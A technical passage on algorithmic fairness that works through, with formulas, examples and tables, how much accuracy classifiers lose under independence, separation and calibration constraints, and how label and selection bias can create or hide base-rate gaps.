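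The bound also concerns the total error, while the cost of independence is the increase in error over the best unconstrained classifier. An experiment by Zhao and Gordon shows how much the two can differ. They trained a neural network to predict the income label in the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census. The base rates were 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, so the bound under exact independence is their difference, 0.197. The unconstrained network's error rates for the two groups already added up to 0.275, which is above the bound.

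They then trained a second network to predict a person's sex from the first network's internal features, and penalised the first network when the predictions were correct. A moderate penalty reduced the selection-rate gap from 0.189 to 0.032 and raised the overall error from 15.7% to 16.6%. A penalty ten times as large reduced the gap only to 0.028 but raised the error to 20.1%. Because the gap barely shrank further, the additional 3.5 points of error probably reflect the training method more than the loss of accuracy that independence requires.

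### The most accurate classifier with equal selection rates

To find the loss in accuracy, we need the most accurate classifier that satisfies the constraint. Let r be the probability that a person has a positive label, given their features and group. Reversing the optimal decision for that person raises the probability of an error from the smaller of r and 1 − r to the larger, so it adds |2r − 1| to the expected number of errors. This increase is close to zero when r is near 1/2 and close to one when the label is nearly certain.

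Suppose the unconstrained classifier selects Group A at the higher rate. To equalize the rates with the fewest added errors, the lender rejects the people in Group A whose probabilities are just above 1/2 and approves the people in Group B whose probabilities are just below 1/2. If the groups are of equal size, the two thresholds must move by the same amount, to 1/2 + t for Group A and 1/2 − t for Group B, where t is the value that makes the selection rates equal. Otherwise, the lender could make fewer errors by reversing fewer decisions in one group and more in the other.

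For groups of any size, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derive thresholds of

1/2 + t/(2q) for Group A and 1/2 − t/(2(1 − q)) for Group B

where q is Group A's share of the population. The threshold moves further in the smaller group, since one reversed decision there changes the selection rate more. If Group B is 20% of the population, its threshold moves four times as far as Group A's.

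Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, also cover classifiers that cannot use the group as an input. Let r(x) now be the probability of a positive label given only the features, and g(x) the probability that someone with those features belongs to Group A. For a constraint on the gap in selection rates, their rule is to approve a person if

r(x) > 1/2 + λ · (g(x) − q)

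where λ sets the strength of the constraint. The more strongly someone's features suggest Group A, the higher the threshold they face. When the group is an input, g(x) is always 1 or 0, and the rule reduces to one fixed threshold per group.

The loss in accuracy is then the sum of |2r − 1| over everyone whose decision the constraint reverses, divided by the size of the population. Menon and Williamson explain this loss by how closely label and group align. It is large when the features that make a positive label likely also make people likely to belong to one group, because the constraint must then reverse decisions about people whose labels are fairly certain. In one of their examples, a feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the label is positive above 0, and people belong to the first group above some cutoff. With a cutoff of 0, label and group coincide. As the cutoff rises, they coincide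 for fewer people, and the constraint reduces accuracy less.

### A worked example

Take two groups of equal size with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. There is one feature, x. In both groups it has a normal distribution with variance 1, and its mean is +1 among people with a positive label and −1 among people with a negative label. The classifier knows x and the group. By Bayes' rule,

log( r/(1 − r) ) = log( p/(1 − p) ) + 2x

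where p is the group's base rate. A threshold of c on the probability therefore corresponds to a feature value of

x = ½ · ( log( c/(1 − c) ) − log( p/(1 − p) ) )

Without a constraint, c is 1/2 in both groups, so the feature threshold is 0 in Group A and ½ · log(0.7/0.3), or 0.42, in Group B. Requiring equal selection rates gives t = 0.229, solved numerically. The error rates then follow from the normal distribution.

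| | Group A, unconstrained | Group B, unconstrained | Group A, equal selection rates | Group B, equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on r | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Threshold on x | 0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | −0.07 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| True positive rate | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Error rate | 15.9% | 13.9% | 18.7% | 16.6% |

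Requiring independence raises the overall error by 2.8 percentage points, from 14.9% to 17.7%. With 1,000 people in each group, the constraint turns 119 approvals in Group A into rejections and 111 rejections in Group B into approvals. These 230 reversals add about 56 errors, or 24 for every 100 reversals.

Without the constraint, the selection rates differ by 0.23, more than the base rates do, because the optimal classifier sets a higher threshold on x for Group B, whose members are less likely to have a positive label than Group A members with the same x. When selection rates must be equal, the threshold is higher for Group A. At x = 0.2, the constrained classifier approves members of Group B and rejects members of Group A, although the probability of a positive label is 0.39 in Group B and 0.60 in Group A.

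Most of the accuracy loss comes from the last steps towards equality. Halving the difference in selection rates, from 0.23 to 0.115, lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, and removing the other half lowers it by a further 2.1. Zeng and colleagues prove that this pattern is general, because the lowest achievable error is a convex function of the permitted difference. Each further equal reduction in the difference therefore raises the error by at least as much as the one before.

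All of this assumes that the classifier may use the group, which rules on sensitive data often prohibit (Zhao 2021, *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*). In this example, the prohibition would greatly reduce accuracy. Among people with the same label, the feature x has the same distribution in both groups, so any classifier that sees only x satisfies separation. Because separation and independence are incompatible for any informative classifier, also requiring independence makes the decisions uninformative. The best remaining option is to reject everyone, which gives an error of 40%, compared with 15.4% for the best unconstrained classifier that sees only x.

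### How the cost changes with the gap

In the next table, the base rates move closer together. The groups are still equal in size, the overall share of positive labels is still 0.4, and the feature keeps the same distributions. The classifier again takes the group as an input.

| Base rates | Gap | Correlation | Unconstrained error | Error with equal selection rates | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
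| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 13.3% | 23.5% | 10.2 |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 14.9% | 17.7% | 2.8 |
| 0.45 and 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 15.3% | 16.0% | 0.7 |
| 0.425 and 0.375 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 15.3% | 15.5% | 0.2 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 15.4% | 15.4% | 0 |

Halving the gap in base rates cuts the loss of accuracy here to roughly a quarter. A smaller gap requires fewer reversed decisions, and the people affected have probabilities closer to 1/2, so each reversal also reduces accuracy less.

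Roh and colleagues describe the relationship using the correlation between group and label. They measure alignment as P(Y=1 | G=A) + P(Y=0 | G=B), which equals 1 plus the base-rate gap. They conclude that a higher correlation worsens the trade-off between accuracy and independence if the group sizes and the overall share of positive labels stay fixed. Both are fixed in the table, where the loss in accuracy rises with the correlation. When the overall share varies, Roh and colleagues multiply the correlation by a correction factor, which in effect converts it back into the base-rate gap.

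Zhao and Gordon's measure of alignment is simpler than Menon and Williamson's because it uses only the base rates and leaves out the features. However, populations with the same gap in base rates can lose different amounts of accuracy under equal selection rates. If the feature in the worked example had means of +2 and −2, the unconstrained error would be only 2.2%. Equal selection rates would raise it to 10.1%, an increase of 7.9 points instead of 2.8. The two groups' error rates would add up to 0.202, barely above Zhao and Gordon's bound of 0.2, compared with 0.353 for the original feature. Better features reduce the total error under equal selection rates but can increase the accuracy lost to the constraint, because fewer people have probabilities near 1/2.

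Xian and colleagues construct two cases in which the gap in base rates is a poor guide to the accuracy lost by requiring equal selection rates. In the first, everyone in one group has a positive label, and each person in the other has a positive label with probability 1/2. The gap is 0.5, but no accuracy is lost. Approving everyone satisfies independence, and no other rule is more accurate, because any decision about someone in the second group has a 1/2 chance of being right.

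In the second case, both groups have a base rate of 1/3. The features determine every label in the first group and carry no information about the labels in the second. The most accurate classifier approves a third of the first group and nobody in the second, so it violates independence even though the base rates are equal. With groups of equal size, its error is 16.7%. The most accurate way to equalize selection rates is to also approve a random third of the second group, which raises the error to 22.2%.

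Equal base rates therefore guarantee no loss of accuracy only when perfect prediction is possible. Even when it isn't, no accuracy is lost if the probabilities r have the same distribution in both groups. The last row of the table meets this condition because the groups there have the same base rate and the same feature distributions.

The thresholds and the loss of accuracy depend only on r and the group, so an analyst can estimate the best achievable trade-off without the underlying features. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) do this in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* by searching over thresholds on a list of probabilities. On the Adult data, they took the probabilities from a logistic regression, and their estimated curve still showed lower error than every fairness algorithm they compared. If the probabilities are accurate, such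 a curve helps to show how much of an algorithm's lost accuracy is due to the fairness criterion and how much is due to the algorithm itself.

### Numeric outcomes

Independence also limits accuracy when the outcome is a number, such as income, and the prediction must have the same distribution in both groups. Zhao proves that the two groups' prediction errors then add up to at least the Wasserstein distance between the groups' outcome distributions. This distance is the smallest average amount the values in one distribution must move to turn it into the other.

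For the mean absolute error, the sum is therefore at least the difference between the groups' average outcomes. The average of a 0/1 label is the base rate, so for such labels this bound is the base-rate gap. For numeric outcomes, the distance can be positive even when the averages are equal, for instance if incomes are more spread out in one group.

In one of Zhao's examples, the two groups have identical features, but their outcomes follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means of −1 and +1. The Wasserstein distance between these distributions is 2. Predicting the midpoint between the two groups' outcomes for each set of features gives an error of 1 for everyone, so the two groups' errors add up to 2. The bound is tight because this sum equals the Wasserstein distance.

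*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) and *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020) give the exact increase in mean squared error from requiring independence when the group is an input. The best predictor that satisfies independence keeps people's ranks within their own group and gives everyone at a certain rank the average of the groups' original predictions at that rank, weighted by group size. Suppose two groups of equal size have original predictions with the same spread but averages that differ by d. The predictor shifts each group's predictions by d/2 toward the other's, which adds d²/4 to the mean squared error.

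## What equal error rates and calibration cost in accuracy

A perfect classifier satisfies both separation and calibration, even when base rates differ. These two criteria can therefore reduce accuracy only when prediction is imperfect, whereas independence forces errors whenever base rates differ.

As with independence, the losses below refer to whichever label the lender uses to compute the rates.

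### ROC curves and the points both groups can reach

Each threshold on a score gives a group one false positive rate and one true positive rate. Lowering the threshold approves more people, so both rates rise. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical. It runs from (0, 0), where the classifier rejects everyone, to (1, 1), where it approves everyone. The curve for a useless score follows the diagonal between these corners, and the curve for a better score bends further towards (0, 1), which is perfect prediction.

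A lender can also choose at random between two thresholds for each applicant. The resulting rates are a weighted average of the rates at the two thresholds, so the lender can reach any point on the straight line between the two corresponding points. For each group, the lender can therefore reach any point between the diagonal and that group's curve.

Separation requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie in the overlap of their two regions. Hardt and colleagues use this to adjust a finished classifier. Their method selects the point in the overlap with the lowest expected loss, then finds the thresholds that bring each group there. If the point lies on one group's curve but below the other's, the second group needs a random mixture of thresholds. Equal opportunity only requires the two groups to have the same true positive rate. Each group can reach any true positive rate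 on its own curve with a fixed threshold, without randomisation.

The method also works when the only available output is a yes-or-no prediction. Take the 60 orange and 40 blue loan applicants, whose false and true positive rates are (0.40, 0.70) and (0.20, 0.40). The lender can approve some random share of the people whom the model predicts will repay, and another share of those it predicts will default. These shares are the only four variables, two per group, and a linear program finds the best values. If a bad loan costs twice as much as turning away a good borrower, the solution is:

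| | Orange group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|
| Approved if the model predicts repayment | 62.5% | 100% |
| Approved if the model predicts default | 0% | 6.25% |
| False positive rate | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| True positive rate | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The lender's expected loss rises from 48 to about 54, counting each rejected good borrower as 1. Separation can also make a weak classifier useless. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the best solution under separation is to approve all 100 applicants, which makes 40 mistakes, compared with 36 for the original model.

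Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original score is Bayes-optimal, this adjustment gives the most accurate classifier that satisfies separation, so retraining the model cannot improve on it.

### When one group is harder to predict

If the score predicts better in one group than in the other, the overlap is smaller than that group's own region, which can reduce accuracy even when base rates are equal.

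We can see how much by changing the earlier example with a normally distributed feature. Both groups have a base rate of 0.5. The feature's means for positives and negatives are still +1 and −1 in Group A, but are now +0.5 and −0.5 in Group B. Group B's ROC curve now lies entirely below Group A's.

| | Unconstrained | Equal opportunity | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, A / B | 0.84 / 0.69 | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
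| False positive rate, A / B | 0.16 / 0.31 | 0.11 / 0.42 | 0.31 / 0.31 |
| Error rate, A / B | 15.9% / 30.9% | 16.4% / 31.6% | 30.9% / 30.9% |
| Overall error | 23.4% | 24.0% | 30.9% |

Separation raises the overall error by 7.5 percentage points without helping anyone in Group B. The lender can implement it by tossing a coin for a random 44% of Group A. Equal opportunity raises the error by only 0.6 points, but it widens the gap in false positive rates from 0.15 to 0.30.

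Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in the first result. A lender that must satisfy separation cannot use its better predictions for Group A until it predicts Group B equally well, so it has a reason to collect better features and more data on Group B. Whether a lender would do so depends on what the data cost and whether better features exist.

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves a related bound for criteria that compare total error rates. Let e be the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve in the harder group. If the other group's error rate is a fraction k of the harder group's, with k at most 1, the overall error is at least k·e. In the example, equal error rates therefore require an overall error of at least 30.9%. If Group A's error rate is allowed to be four fifths of Group B's, the bound falls to 24.7%. The bound also applies to separation here because the base rates are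 equal. When base rates differ, two groups with the same true and false positive rates can have different total error rates.

A group may be hard to predict for reasons other than noisy features. Than also proves that finite data can produce unequal errors even when a perfect rule exists, and that a model class too simple for one group's pattern can produce them even with unlimited data. More data on the group can reduce the error in the first case, and a more flexible model can reduce it in the second.

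### When the gap moves the best thresholds

Separation can also reduce accuracy when the ROC curves coincide. In the original example, both groups have the same curve, but the most accurate point on it depends on the base rate, which is 0.5 in Group A and 0.3 in Group B, so the best thresholds on the feature were 0 and 0.42 respectively.

Separation requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The best choice is a common threshold of 0.20, which gives rates of 0.79 and 0.11. Overall error rises by about half a percentage point, from 14.9% to 15.4%, compared with 2.8 points under equal selection rates. With 1,000 people in each group, separation reverses 96 decisions and adds about 10 errors, while equal selection rates reverse 230 and add 56.

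The thresholds on the probability r of a positive label show why fewer decisions change. Sharma and colleagues give the thresholds of the most accurate classifier under equal opportunity as

1/(2 − λ/(q·p_A)) for Group A and 1/(2 + λ/((1 − q)·p_B)) for Group B

where q is Group A's share of the population and λ takes the value that equalises the true positive rates. In this example λ is 1/12, which gives thresholds of 0.60 and 0.39. Equal selection rates required 0.73 and 0.27, much further from 1/2. Equal opportunity and separation coincide here because two groups with the same ROC curve and the same true positive rate also have the same false positive rate.

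In the next table, the gap varies while the overall share of positive labels stays at 0.4. Both costs are percentage-point increases in overall error.

| Base rates | Gap | Cost of equal selection rates | Cost of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 10.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.45 and 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The error under separation is 15.4% in every row, so the accuracy lost to separation grows only because the unconstrained classifier improves. As the gap widens, group membership becomes more informative about the label, and separation prevents the classifier from using that information.

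Better features reduce the accuracy lost by requiring separation, although they increased the loss from requiring equal selection rates. If the means move to +2 and −2, the loss from separation falls from 0.5 points to 0.06.

The signal that Matsui Smola and Smola measured on Adult, COMPAS and ACS does not depend on the base rate. They found that only the easier group lost signal under separation. That result therefore includes the loss from unequal ROC curves, but not the loss from moving each group's threshold away from its most accurate value.

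### A lower bound on the error

The Zhao and Gordon bound on the error under independence disappears under separation, but Matsui Smola and Smola prove a different one. If base rates differ and π is the overall share of positive labels, a classifier that satisfies separation has

error ≥ min(π, 1 − π) · (1 − gap in selection rates / |p_A − p_B|)

Under separation, the gap in selection rates equals the base-rate gap times the signal, |TPR − FPR|, so the fraction in the bound equals the signal. The error is π(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)FPR, and replacing both weights, π and 1 − π, with the smaller of the two gives the bound.

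The bound is exact if positives are the minority and the classifier makes no false positives, or if positives are the majority and it makes no false negatives. For example, suppose a lender approves half of the creditworthy applicants in each group and nobody else. If the groups are of equal size and have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, their selection rates differ by 0.1, so the bound is 0.4 × (1 − 0.1/0.2) = 0.2, which equals the lender's actual error.

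As the selection rates approach each other, the bound rises to min(π, 1 − π), the error of giving everyone the same decision. It therefore measures how much accuracy a classifier must give up to move towards independence while keeping separation.

### Noise confined to one group

The accuracy a classifier loses by satisfying separation can depend on how a feature's errors are distributed, even if their average rate stays the same. Van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, constructs an extreme case with two groups of equal size, each with a base rate of 0.5. The classifier sees one yes-or-no signal about the label but does not see the group. If the signal is wrong for 5% of people in each group, following it gives an error rate of 5% and satisfies separation.

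Now suppose the signal is always right in Group A and wrong for 10% of people in Group B. Following it still gives an overall error of 5%, but the best classifier under separation has an error of 50%.

Let *a* be the chance of approval after a positive signal and *b* the chance after a negative one. Among people with a negative label, the classifier approves a share *b* of Group A and a share 0.9*b* + 0.1*a* of Group B. These shares are equal only if *a* = *b*, so the decision cannot depend on the signal.

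This collapse depends on hiding the group from the classifier and requiring exactly equal error rates. If the classifier could see the group, the lender could reverse a random 10% of decisions in Group A to match Group B's error rates, for an overall error of 10%. If the group stays hidden but the rates may differ by 0.05, a − b can be as large as 0.5 and the error falls to 27.5%. If they may differ by 0.10, the classifier can follow the signal. A small tolerance can therefore matter far more than the choice of model when a lender may not use the group.

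### Why an accurate model tends to be calibrated

Calibration usually does not reduce accuracy, because training already tends to produce it. Suppose 60% of the people in Group B with a score of 0.7 have a positive label. Lowering their scores to 0.6 would reduce the squared or logistic loss that most models minimise. If the model can make this adjustment and there is enough data to reveal the error, training will tend to correct the scores without a fairness constraint.

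Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, make this precise. They compare a score S with r, the probability of a positive label given the features and the group. This ideal score is always calibrated within groups. For squared loss, the excess loss of S over r is the average of (S − r)². The calibration gap is the average distance between a person's score and the actual share of positives among people with that score in their group. It is at most the average of |S − r|, and therefore

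calibration gap ≤ √(excess loss)

For example, an excess loss of 0.0004 guarantees a calibration gap of at most 0.02. Liu and colleagues' theorem also covers logistic loss and violations of sufficiency, with a larger constant. They show that the square-root dependence is unavoidable in the worst case, so a small excess loss can leave a larger calibration gap.

The guarantee is weak if the group matters for prediction and cannot be inferred from the features. In the normal-feature example, a score based only on the feature equals 0.5 at a feature value of 0.20, where 60% of Group A and 39% of Group B have a positive label. This score satisfies separation but is not calibrated within each group. Adding the group as a feature calibrates the score but breaks separation.

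Liu and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds generally. The violation of separation is at least a constant times the variation in base rates, minus a term that shrinks as the excess loss falls. The constant reflects how uncertain the labels are once the features and group are known. Better training on the same features therefore moves a score towards calibration and towards a fixed violation of separation, which better features can reduce.

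In experiments on the Adult data and on defendants from Broward County, Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training gave scores close to calibrated for many choices of group, including groups defined by attributes the model was not given. But calibration is weak evidence that a model is good, because giving everyone their group's base rate is perfectly calibrated and ignores all differences within the group. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration should satisfy only those who are already comfortable with unconstrained learning in the application. A model trained on recorded labels also tends to be calibrated for those labels, whether or not they are correct.

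### Adding one equal error rate to calibration

Calibration and full separation together require perfect prediction when base rates differ. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), examine what happens when a score must be calibrated and satisfy only one error condition. They define a score's false positive rate as the average score among negatives, and its false negative rate as the average shortfall from 1 among positives. Since the average calibrated score equals the base rate p, these rates satisfy

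false negative rate = (1 − p)/p · false positive rate

On a graph of the two rates, each group's calibrated scores lie on a straight line that runs from perfect prediction, where both rates are zero, to the constant score p. When base rates differ, the lines have different slopes, so they meet only at perfect prediction. Equalising just one rate doesn't require perfect prediction, but if neither group's score can improve, the group with the lower rate must get a worse score.

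Pleiss and colleagues do this by withholding information. For a random share of the better-off group, their algorithm replaces the score with the group's base rate. This keeps the scores calibrated, and the share can be set so that the chosen error rate matches the other group's. Applied to the normal-feature example with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, it gives:

| | Calibration only | With equal false negative rates | With equal false positive rates |
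|---|---|---|---|
| Information withheld from | nobody | 39% of Group A | 52% of Group B |
| False negative rate of the score, A / B | 0.22 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.52 |
| False positive rate of the score, A / B | 0.22 / 0.14 | 0.33 / 0.14 | 0.22 / 0.22 |
| Error of decisions at a threshold of 1/2 | 14.9% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

Calibration alone does not reduce accuracy, and separation alone reduces it by half a point, but this method of combining calibration with one equal error rate lowers it by 4.2 or 6.6 points. The method also more than doubles the gap in the other error rate.

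Pleiss and colleagues see two problems with their own solution. It achieves equality by making predictions strictly worse for one group, and it chooses at random whose information to discard, so two people with identical features can receive different scores. They prove that the first problem is unavoidable if the original scores cannot be improved. Another method might spread the burden more evenly within the group, but it could not achieve lower average-score error rates.

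That optimality result does not extend to yes-or-no decisions. In Group A, the lender could replace every score above 1/2 with the average of those scores, 0.84, and every score below 1/2 with 0.16. This raises the false negative rate of the score from 0.22 to 0.27 without changing any decisions. Random withholding would then need to make up only the remaining difference, so the loss in accuracy could be smaller than 6.6 points.

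Pleiss and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. On Adult, the method equalised the false negative rates of men and women but widened the gap in their false positive rates. On a heart-disease dataset of 906 people, they compared middle-aged adults with seniors and equalised a weighted sum of the two error rates, counting a false negative three times as heavily as a false positive. The groups' weighted errors were already similar, so the method had to change little.

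On COMPAS, calibration made equal false positive rates impossible. Even if everyone in the group with the lower false positive rate had been given that group's base rate as their score, its false positive rate would still have been below the other group's. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that practitioners may do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a relaxed version of both.

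### Measurements across eight domains

Narla (2026) ran a larger test of separation on real data in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*. In eight evaluations, Narla applied ThresholdOptimizer, which sets group-specific thresholds following Hardt and colleagues, to as many as three types of model. The groups were mostly racial, but some evaluations compared income bands, types of business, or male and female students. Narla imposed equal selection rates and equalized odds in separate runs.

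The table gives the gap in error rates between the most and least favoured groups, before and after the equalized-odds constraint.

| Evaluation | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.701 → 0.654 | 0.686 → 0.731 | 1.000 → 0.659 |
| Income (US census survey) | 0.728 → 0.314 | 0.732 → 0.836 | 0.767 → 0.417 |
| Law school | 0.543 → 0.060 | not tested | 0.528 → 0.007 |
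| Law school, second version | 0.543 → 0.061 | 0.524 → 0.472 | 0.518 → 0.016 |
| Consumer loans | 0.038 → 0.047 | not tested | 0.053 → 0.049 |
| Agricultural loans | 0.005 → 0.047 | not tested | 0.073 → 0.177 |
| Healthcare use | 0.034 → 0.030 | 0.053 → 0.071 | 0.056 → 0.039 |
| Student performance | 0.204 → 0.188 | 0.263 → 0.180 | 0.314 → 0.114 |

The gap fell in 15 of 21 cases, but it rarely came close to zero outside the law school data. The two law school evaluations use the same records, so the study has seven independent sources.

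Some of the largest values come from tiny groups. The COMPAS test set contained one Native American defendant and seven Asian defendants, and excluding groups with fewer than 30 records lowers gradient boosting's initial gap from 1.000 to 0.296. The tool also set its thresholds on the data used to train the models. Random forests fit their training data almost perfectly, so the thresholds may work poorly for new people.

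Narla reports losses of accuracy alongside the results for equal selection rates. They range from almost nothing to 15.9 percentage points:

- On COMPAS and the census income data, the loss was at most 3.5 points, and one COMPAS model became slightly more accurate.
- On the healthcare data, it was between 7.1 and 13.3 points.
- In the second law school evaluation, it was 1.0 point for the random forest, 14.8 for logistic regression and 15.9 for gradient boosting, although all three models reduced the gap in selection rates by 96% or 97%.

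These figures combine the effect of the fairness constraint with that of a change in objective. The original models used the default threshold, while the adjusted ones maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. If most people have the same label, this change alone can lower ordinary accuracy. On the consumer loans, gradient boosting predicted default for under 4% of borrowers before the adjustment and about 40% afterwards, although only 20% defaulted. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with unconstrained models that also maximise balanced accuracy, which Narla did not run.

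## How biased labelling and sampling create or hide a base-rate gap

The limits and accuracy losses described so far take the base-rate gap as given. But analysts measure the gap in a dataset, and how people labelled and collected the data can create, enlarge or hide it. Favier and colleagues model two such processes, label bias and selection bias. In both, the bias depends only on a person's group and true label. This is a strong simplification, but it makes the effects easy to calculate.

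### Label bias

For each group, let u be the chance that a person with a positive true label gets a negative recorded label, and v the chance that a person with a negative true label gets a positive one. A positive recorded label is then either a true positive that the records have right or a true negative that they have wrong. If a person's true probability of a positive label is r, the recorded probability is

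P(Ỹ=1 | x, G) = (1 − u) · r + v · (1 − r) = v + (1 − u − v) · r

Within each group, the recorded probability is therefore a linear function of the true one, as Favier and colleagues prove. Averaging over the group gives the same relation for the base rates. If p is the true base rate and p̃ the recorded one,

p̃ = v + (1 − u − v) · p

In the invented population, the records wrongly label 200 of Group B's 500 creditworthy loan applicants as not creditworthy, so u = 0.4. With v = 0, the group's recorded base rate is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

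### Selection bias

Under selection bias the labels are correct, but some people are missing. For each group, let k₁ be the chance that a person with a positive label enters the dataset and k₀ the chance for a person with a negative label. Among people with the same features, the positives in the dataset are proportional to k₁ · r and the negatives to k₀ · (1 − r). Dividing one by the other gives

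odds in the dataset = (k₁/k₀) · r/(1 − r)

Selection bias therefore multiplies each person's odds of a positive label by a factor that is constant within their group. The group's base-rate odds, p/(1 − p), change by the same factor. If creditworthy applicants in Group B entered the data at 3/7 the rate of Group B applicants who are not creditworthy, a true base rate of 0.5 would again appear as 0.3.

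Only the ratio k₁/k₀ affects the base rate. Sampling fewer people from Group B regardless of their labels does not change the base-rate gap, although it does affect the correlation. With recorded base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, cutting Group B from 1,000 people to 100 lowers the correlation from 0.20 to 0.12.

Both processes turn 0.5 into 0.3, but they affect individuals in Group B differently:

| True probability | Recorded, label bias (u = 0.4) | Recorded, selection bias (k₁/k₀ = 3/7) |
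|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Under label bias, the probability of being recorded as creditworthy is at most 0.6, even for applicants whose features guarantee that they are creditworthy. Selection bias leaves a probability of 0 or 1 unchanged.

The ceiling comes from assuming that labellers make mistakes about clear cases as often as about borderline ones. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) assume that the labeller favours some groups but otherwise tries to be accurate, so the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. If the bias is a violation of independence, the labeller's odds equal the true odds times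 a constant for each group. Selection bias follows the same formula, although here nobody is missing from the data.

The two processes still have different effects on the base rate. Suppose half of Group B has a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. Multiplying everyone's odds by 3/7 lowers these probabilities to 0.79 and 0.05, so Jiang and Nachum's labeller produces a recorded base rate of 0.42. Selection bias with the same factor produces 0.30, because it also removes more people from the half with the higher probability.

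Earlier decisions can also determine who enters the labelled data. For example, a university sees grades only for the students it admits. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem of selective labels. The decision depends on the features and the group, not directly on the label. Suppose that in each of two groups of loan applicants, half have a 0.9 probability of repaying and half have a 0.1 probability. A lender approves everyone in Group A but only the stronger half of Group B. The base rates among approved applicants are then 0.5 and 0.9, although the groups are identical. Each individual probability is still correct, because the lender selected on features that the dataset contains. If the lender had also used something the dataset lacks, such as an impression from an interview, those probabilities could be wrong too.

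### Gaps that the data create, enlarge or hide

The formulas give the recorded base rates for any combination of true rates and errors:

| True base rates, A / B | What happens to the data | Recorded base rates, A / B | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 40% of Group B's positives get a negative label | 0.5 / 0.3 | created |
| 0.5 / 0.4 | 40% of Group B's positives get a negative label | 0.5 / 0.24 | enlarged |
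| 0.5 / 0.3 | 40% of Group A's positives get a negative label | 0.3 / 0.3 | hidden |
| 0.5 / 0.3 | four in seven of Group B's negatives are missing | 0.5 / 0.5 | hidden |
| 0.5 / 0.3 | 20% of all labels are wrong in both groups | 0.5 / 0.38 | reduced |

The last row shows ordinary noise, where the error rates u and v are the same in both groups. The recorded gap is then the true gap times 1 − u − v, so careless record-keeping tends to make groups look more alike than they are. Equal recorded base rates therefore do not prove that the true rates are equal.

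### Health costs, arrests and tips

The best-known case of label bias comes from American health care. Favier and colleagues summarise a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a widely used algorithm for rating patients' health risks. Among patients the algorithm rated at the same risk, Black patients were on average sicker than white patients. The developers had used health costs as a proxy for health needs, and providers had historically spent less on Black patients with the same needs. In the terms above, if a positive label means high need, u was larger for Black patients. Such errors can create a gap or hide one. If one group has greater needs but providers spend less on that group for the same level of need, the two groups' costs can look alike.

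In criminal justice, the recorded label is usually a new arrest. But Yeom and Tschantz (2018) argue in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* that a judge passing sentence presumably wants to know whether the defendant will commit another crime, caught or not. They cite evidence that police arrest Black Americans at a higher rate than white Americans for the same crime.

The label-bias formula shows how large this difference would have to be to explain the whole gap in the COMPAS data, where the recorded base rates were 0.51 for Black defendants and 0.39 for white defendants. If no arrest was mistaken, v is zero and the recorded rate is (1 − u) · p. For both groups to have reoffended at the same rate, Black reoffenders would then have to have been 1.3 times as likely as white reoffenders to be arrested again. The same arrest data also fit a true gap larger than the recorded 0.12. If police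 missed 30% of reoffenders in both groups, for example, the true gap would be 0.17.

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the Dutch tax authorities introduced a system in 2013 to detect incorrect applications for childcare benefits, and that it used non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud. Favier and colleagues write that the tax administration trained its model on a register of fraud signals, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), which relied heavily on tips from citizens. They consider it plausible that Dutch citizens reported foreigners more readily than Dutch people who had done the same thing.

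Selection bias can make fraud, the positive label, look more common in one group than in another when the true rates are equal. For illustration, suppose 2% of both Dutch and non-Dutch people commit fraud, and 10% of the honest people in each group enter the dataset. If 20% of Dutch fraudsters and 60% of non-Dutch fraudsters enter, the odds of fraud in the dataset are double the true odds for Dutch people and six times the true odds for non-Dutch people. The fraud rates in the dataset are then 3.9% and 10.9%.

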